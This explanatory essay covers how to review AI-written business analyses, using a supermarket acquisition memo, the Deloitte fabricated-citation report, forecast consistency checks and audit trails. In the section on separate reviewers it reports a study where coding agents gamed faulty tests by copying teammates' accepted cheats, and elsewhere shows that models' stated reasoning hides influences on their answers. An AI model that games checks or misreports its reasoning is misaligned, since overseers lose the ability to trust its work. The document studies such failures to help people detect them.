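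Suppose an AI system writes a memo advising the supermarket chain to buy its smaller rival for $120 million. According to the memo, the rival had sales of $200 million last year and made a profit of $8 million. Joint purchasing will save another 1.5% of sales, or $3 million a year, and both amounts will grow by 3% a year. Combining the companies will cost $6 million, and the region's grocery market is worth $4 billion. To value the rival, the system uses a standard formula for a profit that grows at a constant rate forever:

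value = annual profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 10%, the value is $11 million ÷ (10% − 3%) = $157 million, which is $37 million more than the price.

Before checking whether any of these claims is true, the reviewer can rank them by changing each one and recalculating the value:

| Claim | Possible error | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of $3 million | no savings at all | −$43 million |
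| Growth of 3% | 1 point too high | −$20 million |
| Profit of $8 million | $1 million too high | −$14 million |
| Cost of combining the companies, $6 million | should be $12 million | none |
| Market of $4 billion | should be $2 billion | none |

The savings are the first claim to check, because without them the rival is worth $114 million, which is less than the price. The size of the market can be checked later. The "none" beside the cost of combining the companies is a warning sign. A higher cost should lower the value, but the system mentioned the cost and left it out of the calculation.

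This ranking covers only what the system wrote, so the table won't show a lawsuit or an expiring lease that the memo omits. Before reading the memo, the reviewer should therefore list what a memo on such a purchase ought to cover.

### Opening the sources and redoing the sums

The memo bases the savings on a study of supermarket mergers. The study does give a figure of 1.5%, but as a share of what the chains paid their suppliers, not of their sales. The rival pays its suppliers $140 million, so the savings come to $2.1 million. The rival's accounts confirm the $8 million profit, but they include a note that $1 million of it came from selling a warehouse, which can't happen again.

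| Correction | Annual profit with savings | Value | Surplus over the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo as written | $11.0 million | $157 million | $37 million |
| Leave out the warehouse sale | $10.0 million | $143 million | $23 million |
| Correct the savings | $9.1 million | $130 million | $10 million |
| Subtract the cost of combining | $9.1 million | $124 million | $4 million |

The recommendation still holds after every correction, so a reviewer who checked only that would approve the purchase, even though the corrections have removed almost nine tenths of the surplus.

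Current models often miss details like the note about the warehouse. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported how models did on questions about 100 long professional documents, where the answer can depend on a table, a footnote or an exclusion. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all of the experts' criteria on only 33.2% of tasks. Most of its claims could still be right, because the test has about 13 criteria per document, and a model that met each of 13 independent criteria 92% of the time would meet all of them about a third of the time. A reviewer should therefore expect most claims in a long analysis to be right and at least one to be wrong or missing.

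### Numbers with no source behind them

Sometimes a model supplies a figure because it is guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall in fields such as business, law and health that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. One of its measures is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

Rates vary widely among leading models. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That model also came second for the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess at the rest. OpenAI's models had improved sharply earlier in the year, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol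 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The later rise to 59% may not mean that they got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October.

A model's hallucination rate is the share of questions it answers wrongly among those it doesn't know, not among all the questions it answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 65 of 100 questions. The model with a 59% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to about 21 of the other 35, so about a quarter of its full answers are wrong. For the model with a 4% rate, the share is about 2%.

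The test measures what models remember, and a system that can search should guess less often. But a search may find nothing, for example when the rival is a private company that publishes no accounts. If a memo gives a profit margin for such a company without citing a source, the reviewer should treat the figure as a guess until someone finds one.

### What the checks on Deloitte's report caught

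In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the rules and software the department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, the $290,000 report cited research papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

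Deloitte had used AI for seemingly clerical work. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, the firm explains that staff gave AI tools a source list and draft citations to complete and format. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Human reviewers caught some of the errors but not all.

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also looked at the footnotes. Its emails show that three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of nine broken links, describing them as formatting problems. Checking links could not have exposed the invented works, because their footnotes had no links. One of these works was a book about the welfare agency Centrelink, attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar. Deloitte cited it six times, always with page numbers.

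In August, a journalist asked about the invented works, and officials then checked the references one by one. They found misspelt names, wrong dates, and citations of articles that nobody could locate and sections of a law that don't exist. Deloitte had cited the same ombudsman's report five times with the wrong number, but the officials flagged the mistake only three times and marked the reference "Accurate" the other two. Their notes mostly concern whether a source exists and has the right title, author and date, and don't record whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

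Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that a quotation in the main text did not appear in the judge's orders, nor did the paragraph numbers Deloitte gave for it. A reviewer can catch this kind of error in a minute by searching the original for the exact words.

Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to read the source. Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a recommendation about the software's design. The journalist suggested in an enquiry that Carney's argument went against the recommendation, and Deloitte called the objection misguided.

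An invented source can also be replaced with a real but irrelevant one. Deloitte proposed replacing a nonexistent article about social security and the regulation of behaviour with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reports that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and that two academics questioned the relevance of the references to their work. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a second round of corrections followed in February 2026.

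In September 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587 (about US$64,000), and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes but maintained that the corrections did not change its findings. That may be true, because the review also drew on interviews and an analysis of the software's code, and checking the references does not test either of these. But a conclusion that stays the same after its source is removed did not depend on that source, so the reader still needs to find out what it did depend on.

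### Changing the assumptions until the answer changes

After the corrections, the supermarket memo has a surplus of $4 million, which depends on assumptions about the future. Sensitivity analysis means changing these assumptions to see when the recommendation fails. The purchase costs $126 million, including the cost of combining the companies, so the chain breaks even when:

$9.1 million ÷ (10% − growth rate) = $126 million

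The rival is now worth its price only if growth is at least 2.8%, up from 0.8% in the original memo. The growth assumption is still 3%, so the buyer would overpay if it is more than 0.2 percentage points too high.

Several assumptions can also fail together. If a competitor responds to the purchase by cutting its prices, growth may slow, and the chain may have to pass its savings on to customers. The table shows the surplus for different combinations:

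| Annual savings | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1 million | −$12 million | +$4 million | +$26 million |
| $1.05 million | −$25 million | −$11 million | +$8 million |
| None | −$39 million | −$26 million | −$9 million |

Six of the nine combinations lose money, but the nine aren't equally likely, so the chance of a loss isn't necessarily two thirds. The table is more useful for setting a price. With 2% growth and half the savings, the rival is worth about $95 million after the cost of combining, so a board that considers this outcome likely could bid that much.

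An AI system can produce such a table in seconds, but someone else should choose the ranges. GPT-4o's ranges for stock returns were too narrow, and a table that covers only growth rates from 2.9% to 3.1% would make almost any purchase look either safe or clearly bad.

### What a proof checker can't do

A reviewer can settle some of the memo's claims conclusively. The warehouse sale is in the accounts, and $9.1 million divided by 7% is $130 million. The reviewer can also check quotations and company filings, and can test much computer code by running it on a case with a known answer. Future growth rates and competitors' reactions can't be settled this way. The reviewer can look up how fast the rival grew and what competitors did after similar purchases, but two careful people with the same records could still choose growth rates of 2% and 4%.

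In mathematics, software can do the hardest part of the checking. An author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. This works whether a person or a model wrote the proof, because the proof contains everything needed to check its validity. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended.

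No comparable tool can certify a forecast, because its accuracy depends on facts that are not in the analysis and may not exist yet. Everything known about the rival today is compatible with both 2% and 4% growth. A proof checker could certify that if growth is at least 2.8% and the other figures are right, the purchase breaks even, but it could not certify that growth will reach 2.8%.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

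When a judgement takes the form of a probability, a reviewer can test whether it fits the model's other probabilities. For any events A and B:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

Suppose that, in separate sessions, the system gives an 80% chance that regulators approve the purchase, a 70% chance that savings reach $2 million if they approve it, and a 65% chance that both happen. The second rule holds, because 65% is less than 80%. But 80% × 70% is 56%, not 65%, so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

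Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasters that break such rules less often are also more accurate. They applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models. One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. With p for the forecast of an event and q for the forecast of its opposite:

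inconsistency = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%. The measure penalizes errors more near 0% and 100%, where a ten-point error changes the odds much more.

The table shows how strongly inconsistency on four of the checks correlated with the Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also the less accurate ones:

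| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The same question in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The conditional check is the most informative, while the familiar check on opposites gave contradictory results. Even the high correlations need to be read with care, because Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations could therefore help a buyer choose between systems, but passing a check doesn't show that a particular forecast is right.

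Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. The model that Bridgewater and MIT trained to reconcile forecasts also had a clearer advantage in consistency than in accuracy.

A failed check is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, and failures are common. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites more than half the time, where a failure meant a contradiction at least as large as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Small contradictions may only reflect the usual variation between runs, so the reviewer should average several answers to each question before comparing them.

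### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the conclusion. Researchers test whether it does by adding hints to prompts. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Some prompts included a hint, such as someone's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

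The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a 2025 study, it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three scoring methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend on the method. Still, the average was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. If a manager's prompt reveals enthusiasm for a deal, the enthusiasm may influence the model's recommendation without appearing in its stated reasons.

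Users often see only the final answer, which may reveal even less. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out many things.

The reliability of stated reasoning also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, and that models can continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. A ten-step valuation is therefore probably a better guide to how the model reached its result than a paragraph explaining why it chose 3% growth.

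How the model reached a claim matters little when a reviewer can settle the claim. The savings of $2.1 million, for example, follow from the study and the accounts. The model's stated reasons matter more for judgements, because the reviewer may have little else to examine.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes the factor a model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. If the supermarket memo calls the savings decisive, the reviewer can set them to zero in the input and ask again. If the model still recommends the purchase at $120 million, it was relying on something else. The reviewer can then restore the savings and delete the prompt's sentence about the chief executive's enthusiasm for the deal. If repeated runs now give a different recommendation, that sentence influenced the original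 one, even if the memo never mentioned the chief executive.

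## Independent replication and correlated errors

In independent replication, people or systems that have not seen the first answer analyse the question from scratch, instead of checking the memo claim by claim. Someone then compares the results. If the supermarket chain's memo values the rival at $157 million and a fresh analysis gives $124 million, at least one of them is wrong, and the chain can look for the mistake before it pays. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both analyses may contain the same mistake.

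### Four ways to repeat an analysis

The table lists four kinds of replication, from cheapest to most expensive, with examples from the supermarket memo:

| Second analysis | Errors it can reveal | Errors it is likely to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same system, run again | Slips that vary between runs, such as leaving out the $6 million cost of combining the companies | A misreading that the model makes every time |
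| Different model, same documents | One model's habits, such as misreading what the 1.5% savings figure refers to | Anything false or missing in the documents |
| Different model, different sources | A misleading study or a missing set of accounts | Beliefs that both models learned in training, and facts that nobody has put online |
| Human team that has not seen the first answer | Habits common to language models, and gaps that local knowledge can fill | Mistakes that people and models take from the same news or research |

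Using several kinds of replication can help locate a mistake. If two models give different answers from the same documents, the cause is probably a misreading or a difference in judgment. If their answers match on the same documents but differ when each model does its own search, the difference more likely comes from the sources.

None of the four will reveal a badly chosen question. If the question in the brief is whether the rival's sales will grow, but the board needs to know whether the purchase will pay for itself, every replication will have the same flaw.

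### What ten reviewers are worth

Suppose n reviewers estimate the same quantity. They are equally accurate, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a paper on choosing sets of models, represents correlated errors as the sum of a part common to all the models and a part specific to each one. Applied to the reviewers, the common part has variance ρσ² and the specific part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific parts by n:

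variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When reviewers' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is σ²/n. With ten reviewers and a ρ of 0.6, the variance is σ² × (0.6 + 0.04) = 0.64σ², the same as for about 1.6 independent reviewers (1 ÷ 0.64). If each reviewer is typically off by 10 points, the average of all ten is typically off by 8, compared with 3.2 if their errors were independent.

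| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers are worth | 10 reviewers are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding a reviewer who makes different mistakes therefore helps more than adding reviewers who make similar ones. One AI system and one equally accurate human team, with errors correlated at 0.2, are together worth 1.7 independent reviewers. A group of AI systems with errors correlated at 0.6 cannot exceed that, however many systems it includes.

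The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every reviewer is 5 points too optimistic about every deal, the average will also be 5 points too optimistic.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An investor who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

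Correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer, there is a 2% chance that it is wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 70% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the first set. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is then 10%, half the 20% risk of relying on one model.

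Some of the measured agreement between models comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same answer, which was marked wrong, and the paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

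Forecasts have correlated errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search tools, for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The errors, measured as probability minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and concludes that the three models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

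That conclusion is a little too strong, because this measure counts bad luck as a shared error. Two perfect forecasters would both give the true probability, so their errors would be identical and have a correlation of 1. The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models averaged 0.175. If the crowd's 0.084 was all unavoidable luck, a rough correction for it lowers the models' correlation to between 0.5 and 0.6. If some of it was avoidable, the correlation is higher. So 0.6 is realistic for these models, although they are old and a search tool might change it.

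More recent models also make similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the forecasting company Mantic tried 101 combinations of five models on 113 Metaculus questions, using five forecasts per question. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the others.

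Aitchison and colleagues don't give margins of error, and with 113 questions the 1.7 points could be partly luck. Metaculus reports that the highest-ranked open-source bot in its spring 2026 tournament also used a Grok model because of its low correlation with the other models. The least correlated model will change with each generation, so a buyer has to measure the correlations on recent forecasts.

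### Where shared errors come from

Most large models learn from much the same public text, which Spiro suggests is one cause of their shared errors. All three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters on Metaculus tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. The comparison covers only five subjects, but it is a reason not to treat a human team as fully independent.

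Systems that read the same news can also repeat the same mistake, for example when twenty websites copy one wrong report about a merger. Using a different search provider for the second analysis should reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy, because when Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model and different search set-ups, no provider was clearly better than the others.

The market price is a third cause of correlated errors. AI systems that start from the price will agree with one another whether or not it is right. Good Judgment gives an example that it selected from its own record. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung to reflect a higher chance that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Ten AI systems that relied on futures prices that week would all have moved the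 wrong way. If a bet depends on the market being wrong, at least one analysis should therefore be done without the price.

### Models that judge their own work

Instead of repeating the analysis, a company could ask a second model to grade it. This is cheaper, but the grade depends on which model gives it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave to the same answer:

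self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The answer is the same in both terms, so its quality cancels out. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Giving the judges explicit criteria didn't remove the preference, and telling them who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

Another model from the same developer may not provide an independent enough check. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges still favored their own family, giving its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Much of the difference was associated with how predictable the judge found the text. The order of the answers mattered even more. Swapping the two answers in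 a pair changed the judges' choice of winner 55.4% of the time. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two investment memos should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

A model acting as judge can also approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge's own answers were wrong. For a large bet, it is safer to have the second model do the analysis from scratch and let a person compare the two analyses.

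### Why AI reviewers should work separately

Reviewers that start out different can become alike if they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

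When the record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, while 2% of the others did.

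All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test every time. Nobody seems to have tested whether bad habits spread the same way among agents that analyse investments, but they plausibly could. Suppose several AI reviewers share a folder, and the software accepts any memo with a figure in every field. If one reviewer guesses a missing profit margin and the software accepts the memo, the others have an example to copy.

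Separate folders and fresh sessions help prevent this. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Three forecasts about colds

The forecasts about colds that Astral Codex Ten collected were close: 7% from FutureSearch, 8.8% from Preseen and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. This agreement makes it unlikely that the 7% came from a fluke in one run or a fault in FutureSearch's software, since Preseen's forecast would probably not have been so close. It is weaker evidence that the true chance is near 7%, because the forecasts may not be independent. Such systems usually run on a leading commercial model, so both companies may have used the same one. Both systems and the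 superforecaster could also have read the same articles about fifty years of failed vaccines. If a laboratory has promising results that it hasn't published, all three forecasts are too low. The post also doesn't mention whether the superforecaster had seen the AI forecasts before answering. If so, they may have influenced the answer.

Two forecasts can also match by accident. Suppose success requires an effective product and wide adoption. One analyst gives the product a 10% chance and adoption 70%, while another gives the product 70% and adoption 10%. Both arrive at 7%, but they disagree about whether the product or its adoption is the main obstacle, which matters to a donor deciding what to fund. Comparing their estimates for each condition would reveal the disagreement.

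Whether the forecasts agree closely enough depends on the decision. A donor who would fund the project at any chance above 2% would fund it under all three forecasts. If the project needs at least an 8% chance to be worth its cost, Preseen's forecast is a reason to fund it, but FutureSearch's is a reason to refuse.

### Ten bots or 274

In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, scoring −0.26, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A score of −12.08 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 62% when the professionals give it 70%.

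The correlation formula can't explain this drop, because adding equally accurate forecasters never makes an average worse. Metaculus found a similar pattern in the spring and attributes it to the weaker bots in the larger teams. Their errors must also have been correlated, since independent errors would have largely cancelled out in a group that big. One likely reason is that more than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and used the same prompt with different models.

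In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus picked the team members by their scores on other questions, so the small teams' better results don't come from choosing winners afterwards. A company can likewise test several systems on past questions and keep the two or three accurate ones whose errors differ most.

### A blind replication of the supermarket purchase

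Metaculus kept the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots, and a company can separate its own analysts in a similar way. For the supermarket purchase, the procedure could be:

1. Someone who doesn't gain from the deal writes a brief that defines the question, the deadline and the estimates needed, such as growth, savings and one-off costs. The brief leaves out the $120 million price, the first memo and the chief executive's opinion.
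2. A model from a different developer works from the brief in a fresh session, with a different search provider.
3. Two or three people who know the grocery trade also work from the brief, without AI and without seeing either model's answer.
4. Each group sends its estimates, reasons and main sources to the person who wrote the brief, who shows them to nobody until all have arrived.
5. That person compares the separate estimates first and the totals second.

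If every analysis supports the same decision, the company can stop there, as long as it doesn't count three correlated analyses as three independent ones. If they support different decisions, the next step is to find the estimate that causes the disagreement and look for a fact that settles it. Going with the majority would be a mistake, because the outlier may be right, as it was in the WorldAtlas case.

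Suppose both models forecast that the rival will grow by 3% a year, while the human team forecasts 2% because a discount chain has applied to build two stores nearby. Someone can look up the planning applications in an hour. If they exist and the models' forecasts left them out, the company should give this information to both models and the team and get a new growth estimate from each.

If no fact settles the disagreement, how to handle it depends on the size of the bet. For small, repeated bets, a weighted average is best. Suppose two AI systems and a human team are equally accurate. The systems' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with the human team's. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are 43% for the human team and 29% for each system. If both systems forecast 70% and the team forecasts 45%, the weighted average is about 59%.

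For a one-off purchase, the company can limit its price to what the most cautious credible estimate supports. This rule can reject good deals, and it becomes stricter with every analysis added. If unbiased reviewers have independent errors of about 10 points, the lowest of three estimates will average about 8 points below the truth, and the lowest of ten about 15. The company should therefore fix the number of analyses in advance and drop an estimate only if someone finds an error in it. With the corrected savings and 2% growth, the rival is worth about $108 million after subtracting the cost of combining the companies. The chain should offer no more than that unless someone can show that the human team's growth estimate is wrong.

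## Audit trails, model validation and legal responsibility

An audit trail is a time-stamped record that lets others reconstruct how a company reached a conclusion and acted on it. If the supermarket chain buys its rival and the savings have not appeared three years later, the board will need this record to find out whether the model was wrong, somebody changed its figures, or the bet was reasonable but went badly.

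### What to record before the outcome

For the purchase, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will joint purchasing save at least $2.1 million in the third year, according to the audited accounts? | Did the forecast come true? |
| Model and settings | Dated model version, search provider, and any formula that adjusts the final probability | Which system made the forecast? |
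| Prompts | Full text, with every document the analyst uploaded | Did the wording favour the deal? |
| Sources | Saved copies of the pages the system read | What could the system have known? |
| Every run | Eleven forecasts from 48% to 71%, including two that the analyst discarded after a failed search | Did someone pick a convenient answer? |
| Human changes | Growth cut from 3% to 2% because of two planned discount stores, with the name of the person who cut it | Did the change make the estimate better? |
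| Stake and reason | Maximum bid of $108 million, based on 2% growth | Did the bid follow from the analysis? |

Saved copies of sources matter because the page at a link may change after the system reads it. Discarded runs matter too, because nobody can score the system fairly without them. Suppose a system makes ten forecasts of the probability that a fair coin will land on heads. They average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the highest is typically about 65% and the lowest about 35%. If the supplier waits for the toss, then reports only the highest forecast after heads or the lowest after tails, the system's Brier score will be about 0.12. An honest forecaster can't expect to score better than 0.25 on a fair coin.

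Selection can also mislead when nobody intends it. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* saved its market scans, its forecasts with a short reason for each, and its decisions, including the trades that its filters would have blocked. The forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.258 on the settled questions that passed the filters, against 0.329 on all settled questions. A customer who saw only the lower score would think the forecaster much better than it was. The complete archive also made the study's comparison of betting rules possible.

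A date typed by the forecaster is weak evidence of when a forecast was made. A company can get stronger evidence with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the forecast produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The company can send the string to its auditor on the day of the forecast without revealing the forecast. After the outcome, the auditor recomputes the string from the file and checks that it matches the one the company sent.

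Someone could still prepare two records, one that forecasts success and one that forecasts failure, and later show only the right one. Linking the entries prevents this:

string for entry n = hash(entry n + string for entry n − 1)

Once the auditor holds the latest string, nobody can remove or rewrite an earlier entry without breaking the chain. The chain doesn't include runs that were never logged, such as twenty attempts on an analyst's personal account. If all runs go through the company's account, the auditor can check for missing ones by comparing the log with the supplier's invoice.

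### When nobody can repeat the run

AI companies regularly withdraw old models, after which a customer can read the record of an analysis but can't rerun it. Even while a model is available, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a rerun that gives a probability of 62% instead of the recorded 70% doesn't show that the record is false.

Many reruns are more informative than one. If twenty reruns average 55% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the original 70% was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one run in a hundred would be that high by chance. Either someone picked it from a large number of runs, or something in the set-up has changed.

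Rerunning a forecast after the outcome is known can let later information into the result (look-ahead leakage), so the rerun needs the saved sources and the original model rather than a newer one. A company can keep the original model if it chooses one with downloadable files, but the most accurate systems mostly run on commercial models that customers can't copy.

A complete record also doesn't reveal why the model gave its answer, because the model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer. The record shows the model's inputs, its outputs and what people did with them. In the two cases below, that information would have been enough to expose most of what went wrong.

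### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated what companies were worth, another estimated risk, and a program called the optimizer balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an error in this model that lasted more than two years. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

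In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5% that arrived as 0.05 would therefore look like 0.05%, a hundredth of its real size. As a result, the optimizer gave almost no weight to risks that many companies share, such as a slump in one industry.

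Nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the firm's simulations didn't detect the error. Clients complained that their portfolios did badly and were too concentrated in certain industries. In June 2009 an employee comparing the model with a newer version found the cause and wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the firm's co-founder and chairman told those who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to fix it until the new version was ready.

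In early September the employees admitted the error to a team in London that was already investigating the complaints. Later that month, the investment committee approved a change that corrected the error for US portfolios, although some members didn't know it existed. In October a director asked about the model's poor results, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive found out in November, when an employee felt compelled to speak up, and clients found out in April 2010.

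The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million, which the firm had to repay on top of a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry.

An independent test of the code in 2007 would very likely have caught the error. A tester could have given the optimizer two invented shares with the same expected return, one in a calm industry and one in a volatile one, and checked that it gave more weight to the first. The tester would have known the right answer in advance, whereas a simulated portfolio can look plausible even when part of the risk model has no effect.

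The concealment is harder to prevent. AXA Rosenberg already required staff to tell top management about any control failure that cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000, but staff who knew of the error followed the chairman's instruction instead. Only a small group around him had full access to the code. A reviewer who had separate access and reported directly to the board would have made the error much harder to hide. A change log that the investment committee could read would have done the same, because someone would have had to write down why the model needed changing. The settlement required an outside consultant to review how the firm documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

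### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

In January 2025 the SEC announced that employees of the hedge fund manager Two Sigma had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm had not addressed them until August 2023. The firm had also failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which affected its investment decisions. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

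The SEC's order traces the vulnerability to a database of model settings that many employees could edit. Changes to these settings hurt some funds but improved the results of others by more than $400 million, so a check for losses alone could have missed much of the effect.

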